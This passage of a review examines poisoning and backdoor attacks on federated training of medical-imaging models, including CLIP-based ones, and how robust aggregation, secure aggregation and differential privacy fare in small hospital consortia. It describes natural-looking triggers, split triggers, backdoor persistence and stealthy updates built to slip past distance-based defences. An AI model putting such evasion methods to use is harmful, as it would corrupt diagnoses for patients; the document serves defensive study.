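Besides the evasion attacks described earlier, Fime and colleagues tested a backdoor on their five simulated hospitals, again with medical images and a model built on CLIP. For the weakest of three attack settings, the table shows accuracy on clean images before and after poisoning and the attack success rate on triggered images.

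| Method | Organ CT, clean accuracy | Organ CT, success | Bowel tissue, clean accuracy | Bowel tissue, success | Kidney cells, clean accuracy | Kidney cells, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 33.2% | 70.8% | 84.7% → 18.7% | 99.9% | 59.0% → 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 61.3% | 50.2% | 75.5% → 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.0% → 45.0% | 99.8% |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 40.6% | 0% | 75.8% → 82.2% | 9.4% | 46.0% → 32.1% | 100% |
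| FedBN | 72.9% → 44.7% | 49.9% | 72.9% → 39.5% | 49.1% | 41.7% → 41.2% | 99.6% |

The backdoor attack on FedAvg destroyed the model's normal performance, which a backdoor is supposed to leave intact. On bowel tissue images (the PathMNIST dataset), accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, so any hospital that tested the model on a few dozen of its own slides would reject it. FedAvg looks the most vulnerable only when judged by the attack's success rate, which was 99.9%.

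Some of the models may have assigned every image to the same class. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both had 32.07% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate in all three attack settings. Two different training methods are unlikely to match to the second decimal place unless both models always choose the same class. If that class is the attacker's target, the 100% success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

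The FedProx result on bowel tissue is more worrying. Clean accuracy was 76.0%, slightly higher than without poisoning, so routine validation would have found nothing wrong, yet the trigger worked on about half of the images. On kidney cells, the FedProx and FedBN models also kept almost all their accuracy, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. But those models were poor to begin with and could have favoured the attacker's class even without a trigger.

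The paper's table doesn't support a ranking of the four methods. The paper doesn't describe the trigger, the target class or the share of images that the attacker poisoned. It also doesn't explain what made one attack setting stronger than another, and FedAvg's figures are identical in all three settings. FedPer's clean accuracy on bowel tissue rose by more than six points under attack, which suggests that the clean and poisoned runs also differed in some other way.

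### Triggers that look natural

A coloured square in the corner of a scan would make a radiologist suspicious. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested triggers that could occur in real life, using photographs of faces and traffic signs rather than medical images. In one task, the model classified hair colour, and sunglasses were the trigger for "black". In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign made the model classify the sign as a different one.

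Two of the eight clients were malicious. Together they had 25% of the weight, the same as one of four equally large hospitals. With plain averaging, the sunglasses worked on 81% of test faces for one network design and 92% for another, and the blue cap worked on every stop sign. Clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the accuracy of models trained by the six honest clients alone.

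The attackers also used a training objective that kept their updates close to the global model. It made little difference under FedAvg, where a simpler attack that just mixed triggered and ordinary images achieved 77% and 92% on faces and 97% on stop signs. The objective made the biggest difference against some robust aggregation rules. A crude attack therefore works nearly as well as a sophisticated one against a consortium that uses plain averaging.

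In medical images, the trigger might be something already in the picture, such as a ruler next to a mole or a pacemaker on a chest X-ray. An attacker could then use the backdoor without editing a file. But if the model answered "no tumour" whenever an X-ray showed a pacemaker, it would do so for every patient with one, including those who have nothing to do with the attack. This makes the backdoor more dangerous, but also easier to find if someone checks the model's accuracy separately for patients with pacemakers.

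A backdoor can still work when clients share fewer parameters. In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) studied federations that leave CLIP unchanged and train only a short learned prompt, a set of numbers that accompanies the class names. A quarter of the clients added a trigger, a faint noise pattern, to some of their images. Clean accuracy fell by no more than three points on photographs of flowers, pets and textures. With the trigger, the model assigned 42% of flower images, 35% of texture images and 16% of pet images to the attacker's class. These rates are well below those for the sunglasses and the blue cap, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the smaller number of shared parameters.

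### Splitting a trigger among several clients

Several malicious clients can each train on one piece of a backdoor trigger. Many papers report that this makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect. This could matter when one hospital counts as several clients, as a hospital with three imaging systems does in FLamby's skin-lesion dataset.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of attacks that split a trigger among several attackers. None of the studies could separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers, because they compared several attackers with pieces to fewer attackers with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues tested the two effects separately in 875 training runs on digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs.

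Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. With equal tuning for the split and unsplit versions, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points, depending on how they arranged the pieces. A hospital that controls three clients therefore gains mainly from their combined weight and does not need to split the trigger.

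Splitting the trigger does create a problem for anyone inspecting the finished model, because the models also responded to single pieces of it. The best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. A consortium that removes a model's response to a suspicious pattern should also test the parts of that pattern.

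### How long a backdoor lasts

A consortium that discovers a poisoner will probably expel it and continue training. This removes the backdoor only if further training by the honest clients erases it. Twelve of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed never tested the backdoor after a period of purely honest training. A high success rate while the attacker is still sending updates doesn't indicate how long the backdoor will last.

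The available figures vary widely. In one of the reviewed studies, after 120 rounds without poisoned updates, a backdoor still worked on 99.5% of handwritten digits, 79.5% of small photographs and 57.8% of traffic signs.

Repeated attacks make a backdoor last longer. In one experiment, Lian and colleagues had attackers send enlarged updates in up to four rounds, followed by 100 honest rounds. Afterward, the backdoor's success rate was 22.8 points higher when four participants had each attacked once with the whole trigger than when a single participant had attacked once. When the single participant attacked four times, the gap shrank to 6.1 points.

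That experiment used small photographs, but the result is worrying for hospital consortia, where members normally take part in every round. A dishonest hospital acting alone has 50 chances to reinforce a backdoor during a 50-round training run.

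## Do robust averaging rules work when only a few hospitals take part?

Robust aggregation rules try to keep a poisoned update from taking over the shared model by replacing FedAvg's weighted mean with a combination that outliers can't distort. Changing the weights isn't enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any fixed, non-zero weights, a single client that knows the other updates can dictate the result. According to Malkani, standard tests of robust rules use 20 to 100 simulated clients. With four to six hospitals, some rules stop working and others turn into simpler ones.

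### Six ways to limit an outlier

In the four-hospital example, the honest updates were +1.0, +0.8, +1.2 and +0.6. When hospital D sent −10 instead of +0.6, the weighted mean fell from 0.94 to −0.12. The rules below count every hospital equally unless stated otherwise.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, or the mean of the two middle values if the number of hospitals is even. After D's attack, the sorted updates are −10, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so the median is 0.9, the same as if D had been honest. Whatever D sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

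The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the rule is meant to withstand. With four hospitals and one attacker, only the two middle values remain, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the number of hospitals and f is the number of attackers the rule is set to tolerate. It then uses the update with the lowest total and discards the others. Blanchard and colleagues limited the sum to near neighbours because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One could drag the centre of all the updates away, and the other could send an update at the new centre so that Krum would choose it. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

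Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates, then averages only the values closest to the median of that set.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because the distances aren't squared, a faraway update pulls no harder than a nearby one. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and then averages:

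v′ = v + (1/n) · Σₖ (Δₖ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ − v‖)

Here v is the reference point, Δₖ is hospital k's update and τ is the largest distance allowed from v. If v is 0.9 and τ is 0.5, D's −10 counts as 0.4, and the result is 0.85.

### How many hospitals each rule needs

The median, the geometric median and centred clipping need an honest majority. If hospitals C and D both send −10, the median in the example falls to −4.6.

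Krum needs more. It compares each update with n − f − 2 neighbours, of which up to f could be attackers. That leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, and Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires at least one:

n − 2f − 2 ≥ 1, so n ≥ 2f + 3

Krum therefore needs five hospitals to withstand one attacker. With four, it judges each update by a single neighbour, which could be the attacker.

Bulyan is stricter still. In the version that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes, Krum first selects n − 2f − 2 updates. Bulyan then drops 2f more, and at least one must remain:

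n − 4f − 2 ≥ 1, so n ≥ 4f + 3

That means seven hospitals for one attacker and 11 for two, so a clinical federation of three to six hospitals can't use Bulyan at all. Malkani checked the rules for the two sizes of federation in the audit described below:

| Rule | 4 hospitals, 1 attacker | 4 hospitals, 2 attackers | 6 hospitals, 1 attacker | 6 hospitals, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
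| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Invalid | Valid | Same as median |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Invalid | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Geometric median | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Centred clipping | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid |

The table counts clients, but one break-in can compromise several of them. An attacker who controlled the skin-lesion hospital with three imaging systems would control half of that federation's clients, and none of these rules' guarantees would hold.

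"Invalid" means that the standard proof doesn't apply, but a newer proof covers more cases. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions of Krum and Multi-Krum that compare each update with one more neighbour. Their guarantee holds whenever honest clients are in the majority, including when one of four clients is an attacker, but it is weak for so small a group. In that case, it allows the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest mean to reach 8.7 times the variance of the honest updates with Krum and 5.8 times with Multi-Krum.

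No rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.5 for one attacker among four hospitals, 0.25 among six and about 0.01 among 100. To see why, suppose three of four hospitals send 0 and the other sends 1. If the hospital that sent 1 is the attacker, the right answer is 0. If that hospital is honest but has unusual patients, and the attacker is one of the three that sent 0, the right answer is the mean of 0, 0 and 1, or about 0.33. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so no rule can return the right answer in both.

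Differences between the hospitals' data make this worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that with such differences, the share of attackers any method can withstand falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²), where B describes how strongly the disagreement between honest hospitals grows with the size of their average gradient. One attacker among four hospitals is therefore too many if B² is 2 or more, and two among six are too many if B² is 1 or more. A server that doesn't know which hospitals are honest can't measure B reliably.

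One remedy makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) replace each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example, A, B and C each become 1.0, and so does the median, which now equals the mean of the honest updates. Another remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in random groups. Malkani points out that bucketing can't work with four hospitals because too few groups would remain to outnumber a bad one.

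### Medical tests with ten clients

*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*, the 2022 study that tested false updates on skin photographs, also introduced a rule called distance-based outlier suppression (DOS). The server compares every pair of clients by the distance and angle between their parameters, works out how unusual each client is, and gives unusual clients much less weight. Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, DOS doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

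*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* compared the rules on chest X-rays, divided equally among ten clients. The table shows the AUC averaged over all training rounds:

| Rule | No attack | One client flips labels | Two send noise, two flip labels | Four send noise | Four send noise or enlarged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
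| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

DOS was the only rule that did well in every column. It also seemed to work better with fewer clients. When 40% of the clients were malicious, its AUC was 0.73 with five clients and 0.67 with 40 clients.

Most of these attacks were easy to spot, however, because noise and greatly enlarged parameters lie far from anything an honest client would send. In *DISBELIEVE*, Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues (2023) showed that harmful updates can also lie close to honest ones. Their attack makes its updates as damaging as possible while keeping them about as close to the honest updates as those normally are to one another, so rules that judge updates by distance have little basis for rejecting them.

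Joshi and colleagues again used ten clients. Four were malicious in the X-ray and skin tests and three in the breast tissue test. The table shows AUC without and with the attack:

| Images | DOS | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.71 → 0.44 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.43 |
| Skin lesions | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.51 |
| Breast tissue | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.50 |

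The paper reports that the attack cut performance by up to 28%, but its results include larger drops, such as Krum losing 40% of its AUC on breast tissue. The trimmed mean held up much better on two of the three datasets, perhaps because it treats each parameter separately and doesn't depend on the distance between whole updates.

The attack requires at least two cooperating clients. In a consortium of four, two clients would be half of the members, enough to defeat every rule in the validity table. In a consortium of six, a hospital that counts as two clients could carry out the attack alone.

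Small deviations can also add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule with no memory of earlier rounds can't fully correct for this, although the proof assumes at least four attackers. They propose that each client send a running average of its updates. This reduces the random variation in honest updates, making it harder for an attacker to pass off a malicious update as normal variation.

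### Every hospital as the attacker

Malkani's audit, from November 2026, comes closest to testing the conditions of a real consortium. It compares FedAvg, Multi-Krum and the six rules above on three FLamby datasets with their natural divisions into clients: skin images from six centres, heart-disease records from four hospitals and breast cancer survival data from six regions. Each client and each pair of clients took a turn as the attacker. Malkani ran every rule except Krum, which always selects a single update, both with and without extra weight for larger hospitals. The audit took 54,214 training runs.

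The attacks included flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and stealthier methods. One well-known stealthy attack was harmless in groups this small. It calculates how far a malicious update can deviate from the average without standing out. With one attacker among four or six clients, that distance is zero, so the attacker just sends the average of everyone's updates. Malkani excluded those runs and added a version of the attack with a fixed deviation.

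With six clients, the robust rules clearly helped. Across all attackers and attacks, accuracy on skin images fell by an average of 9.4 percentage points under unweighted FedAvg and 2.2 to 5.5 points under the robust rules. On the breast cancer data, the score fell by 8.8 points under FedAvg and 1.5 to 2.9 points under the robust rules.

With four hospitals, the unweighted robust rules hardly helped. On the heart data, they reached 64.1% to 65.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 64.3% for unweighted FedAvg. Weighting by hospital size worked better on this dataset, where no hospital has more than 41% of the patients. The weighted versions of the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 4.6 to 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for weighted FedAvg. On the skin images, where one centre holds more than half of the data, weighting made the robust rules work less well.

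### When one hospital outweighs the rest

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the hospitals' values and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest value, until the sum reaches half of the total weight. In the four-hospital example, the weights are 0.1 for D's −10, 0.3 for B's 0.8, 0.4 for A's 1.0 and 0.2 for C's 1.2. The sum passes 0.5 at A, so the weighted median is A's value, 1.0.

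If one hospital has more than half of the weight, the weighted median is always that hospital's value, because the running total of the weights passes the halfway mark there, wherever the value falls in the order. The largest skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median copies its update regardless of what the other five send, which Malkani calls a dictatorship. The weighted geometric median behaves in almost the same way. Weighted centred clipping still uses the smaller centres' updates, but if the largest centre attacks, it can outweigh all the others combined.

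A hospital could also become a dictator by overstating how many scans it has. Malkani assumed that hospitals report these counts honestly. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) give all clients equal weight because they consider self-reported counts unreliable.

### Lost data or attack damage?

When a large hospital attacks, the model suffers twice: it receives harmful updates and loses that hospital's honest ones. A robust rule can prevent only the first kind of harm. To separate the two, Malkani repeated the training with the attacking hospital simply absent. The remaining hospitals processed the same images in the same order. The total change in accuracy then splits into two parts:

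attacked − clean = (absent − clean) + (attacked − absent)

The first bracket is the effect of the lost data and the second is the damage from the attack. The table shows both for an attack by the largest skin centre, in percentage points of balanced accuracy. The last column adds them to the accuracy without an attack:

| Rule | Weighted by images | No attack | Lost data | Attack damage | Accuracy under attack |
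|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | No | 49.6% | −10.6 | −8.5 | 30.5% |
| FedAvg | Yes | 54.8% | −15.9 | −17.6 | 21.3% |
| Median | No | 44.3% | −7.5 | −3.8 | 33.0% |
| Median | Yes | 48.9% | −11.4 | −25.1 | 12.4% |
| Trimmed mean | No | 46.5% | −9.1 | −2.3 | 35.1% |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 48.8% | −12.1 | −3.0 | 33.7% |
| Krum | – | 23.2% | −7.2 | +5.7 | 21.7% |
| Multi-Krum | No | 48.0% | −13.5 | +2.0 | 36.5% |
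| Multi-Krum | Yes | 52.7% | −17.5 | −1.7 | 33.5% |
| Geometric median | No | 44.2% | −7.7 | −3.3 | 33.2% |
| Geometric median | Yes | 49.0% | −14.6 | −19.5 | 14.9% |
| Centred clipping | No | 49.4% | −10.4 | −2.9 | 36.1% |
| Centred clipping | Yes | 54.6% | −15.6 | −16.1 | 22.9% |

The weighted median scored 12.4%, no better than guessing. The unweighted median's score fell by 11.3 points, but two-thirds of that drop came from losing more than half of the training images. The attack itself caused only 3.8 points of the drop, compared with 25.1 under the weighted median.

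The weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum avoided the collapse because they count each hospital equally when discarding suspicious values and apply the weights only to what is left. Malkani recommends either this order or unweighted centred clipping, and says that clipping barely reduces performance when nobody attacks. That is true relative to unweighted FedAvg, but clipping scores 5.4 points lower than the usual weighted FedAvg on the skin images.

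The estimates of how much harm came from losing a hospital's data and how much came from the attack are approximate, because removing a hospital also changes how the rule works. On the heart data, the weighted trimmed mean did 6.0 points better with the largest hospital attacking than with it absent. Trimming leaves two values to average when there are four hospitals, but only one when there are three. This worsened the result of the run without the largest hospital, so the comparison overstates the effect of the lost data and understates the harm from the attack.

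The attack damage in the table also excludes the stealthy attack that hides within the normal spread of honest updates, because comparing it with an absent hospital would have been unfair. On the heart data, the version with a fixed deviation lowered the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy by 0.3 points under unweighted FedAvg and by 9.5 points under the median. A robust rule can make a subtle attack more harmful because a median can jump to a neighbouring hospital's value, whereas a mean dilutes a small shift.

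Only one of Malkani's three datasets contains images, and on it the centres trained only a linear classifier with about 10,000 parameters. The classifier's input was 1,280 numbers per image, computed by a frozen network pretrained on everyday photographs. The fully trained FLamby model scored 61.5% on the same task, well above anything in the table. Rankings may differ for full networks, since Fime and colleagues' results for evasion attacks changed when they stopped freezing the encoder. In Raggio and colleagues' MRI-to-CT experiment with four centres, the median did prevent most of the damage from pure noise. Malkani didn't test backdoors, so we can't tell from the audit whether these rules would stop a hospital from planting one.

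### Who pays when nobody attacks

Robust rules can lower accuracy even in training runs without an attacker. On the skin images, switching from unweighted FedAvg to the unweighted median lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 44.3%, and switching to Krum lowered it to 23.2%. On the breast cancer data, Krum lowered the score from 82.0 to 69.0. It chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 training patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen each region equally often.

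Robust averaging rules disadvantage some hospitals more than others. Malkani found that the unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were furthest from the rest. On the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. On the skin images, it was the largest centre, whose influence fell to about half of an equal share. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and under the geometric median, accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

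The weighted median was the worst rule for the smaller skin centres. Even with no attack, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under weighted FedAvg. With the weighted median, five of the six centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation, so they gained almost nothing from sharing their updates. Under other rules, a skin centre that stayed out would have lost up to 42 points of accuracy on its own patients.

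Patients with rare diseases could lose the most from robust averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with half of the data showing one digit, a quarter showing another, and so on. Even without attackers, the model learned only the two most common of the ten digits when the averaging rule was the median, the geometric median or Krum. If one hospital treats most of a consortium's rare tumours, its updates may also look like outliers.

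Some federations give more influence to clients for which the shared model performs poorly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that this makes honest updates larger, so a server that checks only the size of updates can't distinguish them from an attacker's enlarged ones. A consortium that tries to help such a hospital this way could therefore make it look malicious.

### Trust scores and reference data

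Newer defences try to get around the small number of hospitals by giving the server more information. *FLTrust* (2020) has the server collect a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server trains on it to produce a trusted update, Δ₀, and scores each hospital's update by how closely its direction matches:

trust score = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposite directions. An update that points away from the trusted one therefore scores 0. The server rescales all the updates to the size of Δ₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. In the four-hospital example, D's −10 would have a weight of 0 if the server's own update was positive.

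Scoring hospitals against clean data is attractive for a small consortium because it doesn't require an honest majority. In principle, it could still work if two of four hospitals attacked. But somebody has to supply the data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), this was easy because the model's provider could keep 1,000 images from its own earlier training. In medicine, the server usually has no patient data, and *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) notes that a clean server dataset is not always realistic when regulated institutions work together. A public collection might work for skin lesions, but hospitals whose images differ from it could receive low scores. If one member supplied the data, the defence would depend on that member's honesty and would probably favour hospitals with scanners similar to its own.

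A few reference images may not be enough either. Sun and colleagues tested FLTrust and their own method, FUSE, on small photographs, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. They ran both within a scheme that gives badly served clients more influence. Under the most damaging of seven attacks, accuracy was 43.8% with FLTrust and 73.9% with FUSE, which used only 20 labelled images per class. But FUSE's guarantees assume that each class looks the same at every client and that only the mix of classes differs, which is not true when hospitals use different scanners or stains.

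*OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) combines six measurements of each update, including its similarity to a trusted server update and how much it improves the shared model's performance on validation data. A second model learns to turn these measurements into trust scores. On Alzheimer's MRI scans, Karami and colleagues report about 94% accuracy even with very uneven data, and up to 1.6 points more than FLGuard, an earlier defence. The method still needs trustworthy data at the server, and they assume that at most 30% of clients are malicious, which allows for one attacker among four hospitals but not among three.

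FedSECA needs no reference data. For each parameter, the clients in effect vote on whether it should go up or down, and the votes of clients that usually agree with the others count for more. The server then averages only the updates that agree with the result. Benjamin and colleagues designed the method for federations with few clients, and it requires only that most clients be honest. D's update of −10 would lose the vote three to one. But an honest hospital could be outvoted in the same way if it is the only one with cases of a certain disease.

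Each of these methods relies on clean data at the server, a majority of honest hospitals whose data are reasonably similar, or a good estimate of the number of attackers. Most also require the server to see each hospital's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

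## Can privacy protection and defences against poisoning be used together?

Robust averaging rules compare the hospitals' updates, and those updates can reveal which patients' scans a hospital trained on. A consortium may therefore want to hide the updates from the server, but then most robust rules can't compare them. Some methods offer both kinds of protection, but they reduce accuracy, take more computing time or weaken privacy, and these drawbacks are often greatest for small consortia.

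### Masks that cancel out

Standard secure aggregation hides each hospital's update with random numbers called masks. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

In the four-hospital example, suppose that each hospital first multiplies its update by its weight:

| Hospital | Weighted update | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Mask with D | Sent to the server |
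|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | – | +5 | −3 | +3 | 5.40 |
| B | 0.24 | −5 | – | +2 | −4 | −6.76 |
| C | 0.24 | +3 | −2 | – | +6 | 7.24 |
| D | 0.06 | −3 | +4 | −6 | – | −4.94 |
| Total | 0.94 | | | | | 0.94 |

The server obtains the correct total without learning any single update. In practice, the masks come from such a large range that a masked number looks random. If a hospital disconnects during a round, its masks no longer cancel. The hospitals therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, and the server can use these pieces to remove the leftover masks.

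Now suppose D sends −10 instead of +0.6. Its weighted update becomes −1.00, its masked message changes from −4.94 to −6.00, and the total falls to −0.12. The server may notice that the total has turned negative or that the new model performs badly, but it can't trace the problem to D, whose masked message is less extreme than B's honest one (−6.76).

Under secure aggregation, the server can't calculate a median because it can't see the individual updates. It also can't run Krum, which uses the distances between updates, or FLTrust, which uses the direction of each one. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) describes this as a general conflict, because robust rules require individual updates or statistics about them, and secure aggregation hides both. The server can still test each new global model and reject a bad one, but it won't know which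 hospital to exclude, so a single attacker could block every round.

Raggio and colleagues recommend secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences for their MRI-to-CT model. They tested secure aggregation only against privacy attacks and the median only against poisoning. The two could not have run together with the masking protocol they used.

### What an unprotected update reveals

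The privacy tests show what a consortium risks if it gives up secure aggregation to use median aggregation. The attacker was a server that followed the procedure but tried to learn about patients from the updates.

The first attack was membership inference, which is used to find out whether a particular scan was in a centre's training data. The server calculates how the scan would change the global model and compares the direction of that change with each centre's update. If one centre's update matches much better than the others, the scan probably came from that centre. The attack reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 at the four centres, where 1 is a perfect score.

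Raggio and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound because the attacker already had the patient's MRI and CT. Someone with the scans gains less from the attack than the figures suggest, but could still learn where the patient was treated. In a federation devoted to one disease, membership could also reveal the diagnosis.

In the second attack, gradient inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the scan itself. The attacker starts with a uniform image and repeatedly adjusts it so that its gradient matches the one from the hospital's real scan. After 30,000 steps, the attack had recovered only coarse anatomical shapes, with a structural similarity of 0.16 out of 1, even though each gradient came from one image slice instead of the usual eight, which makes reconstruction easier. The network's batch normalisation layers probably made it harder. The result doesn't rule out better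 reconstructions, because this was a basic version of the attack and newer ones use diffusion models to fill in medical images.

### Does an AUC of 0.23 mean the scans are safe?

With secure aggregation, the AUC for membership inference fell to 0.23 at Centre A, 0.46 at B, 0.56 at C and 0.54 at D, with no loss of image quality. Guessing gives 0.5, so Raggio and colleagues can fairly call the values at B, C and D near-random. They describe the value at Centre A the same way, but an attacker could reach 0.77 there by reversing the scores.

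Chance is the most likely explanation, because Centre A had only 15 patients. If the test compared ten training patients with three others, an AUC at least this far from 0.5 would occur by chance about one time in five. The masks could make such results more common, because the attack compares every scan with the same masked update. If Centre A's training scans resemble each other, one random mask can lower all their scores at once. Repeating the test with new masks would settle the question, since the average AUC should be close to 0.5 if chance is the explanation.

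A larger test on small photographs gave a clearer result. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested an attack that tries to identify which images were used for training. Under plain averaging, 70% of the images the attack picked had been used for training, compared with 50% under secure aggregation.

However, an attack that compares separate updates will fail once the server can't separate them. A fairer test would attack the combined update. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) points out that a dishonest member can still use the combined update to learn whether anyone in the federation trained on a given sample, though not which member did, as long as all members take part in every round. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) similarly warns that secure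 aggregation doesn't limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

The total also hides less when few hospitals contribute. Each hospital receives the new global model and can subtract its own update. In a federation of two, such as the one for breast cancer slides in FLamby, this leaves exactly the other hospital's weighted update. In a federation of four, three hospitals could work together to isolate the fourth's.

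### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, even from the finished model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ eᵇ · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Here b is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, including a patient's scan can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1. With a budget of 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection.

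To protect a whole hospital's contribution, the procedure first clips the update to a maximum size C and then adds random noise in proportion to C:

protected update = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖) + noise

Clipping comes before adding noise because the noise must be strong enough to hide the largest possible contribution, which clipping caps. This cap also limits poisoning. With the clipping limit C set to 1.5, D's −10 in the example shrinks to −1.5, and the weighted mean is 0.73 instead of −0.12. Clipping is less effective against a large hospital. If A sends −1.5 or lower, the mean falls to −0.06. Clipping limits poisoning only if someone other than the attacker enforces it.

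Noise reduces accuracy, particularly in a small consortium. If each hospital's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise in the weighted mean has a standard deviation of 0.82, almost as large as the true value of 0.94. With 1,000 equally weighted hospitals, that standard deviation would be about 0.05. Some of the noise averages out over many rounds, but every round uses part of the privacy budget.

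Protecting individual patients takes less noise than protecting a whole hospital, because one scan among hundreds has little effect on the hospital's update. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each image's gradient and adds noise during local training. A dishonest hospital can skip both steps, so this method doesn't limit poisoning.

*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes an earlier federated study of tissue slides in which DP-SGD remained competitive but lost some accuracy. Raggio and colleagues didn't test differential privacy, but point out that noise is a particular problem for a model whose CT values are used to calculate a radiation dose.

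### What noise does to robust rules

Noise also makes attackers harder to spot. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 would spread the honest updates from roughly −2 to +4, so an attacker's −1.5 would look normal.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, argue that no clever algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely. They restate a result from *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) for participants who trust nobody else to add the noise. When such participants estimate an average, the squared error is at least of the order of

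η/b² + d/(b²n) + ηG²

where η is the share of attackers, b the privacy budget, d the number of parameters, n the number of participants and G² the variance between honest participants. The first term ties privacy to robustness: if the privacy budget halves, the share of attackers must fall to a quarter to keep that term the same. The second is the cost of noise, which is 25 times as high for four hospitals as for 100. The third is the cost of telling attackers from unusual honest participants.

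Some algorithms reach this limit, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The first was tested with seven participants and a model with 69 parameters. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) presents a method that combines clipping, momentum and robust aggregation, with a proof that training converges despite malicious clients and noise, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee an accurate model for a consortium of four.

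The experiments used tables of data instead of images. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, 5 of 20 simulated institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score below combines the share of rare cases that the model found with the share of its alarms that were correct:

| Training | Accuracy | F1 score for the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
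| FedAvg, attacked | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Clipping and noise, attacked | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Clipping, noise and trimmed mean, attacked | 65.1% | 0.119 |

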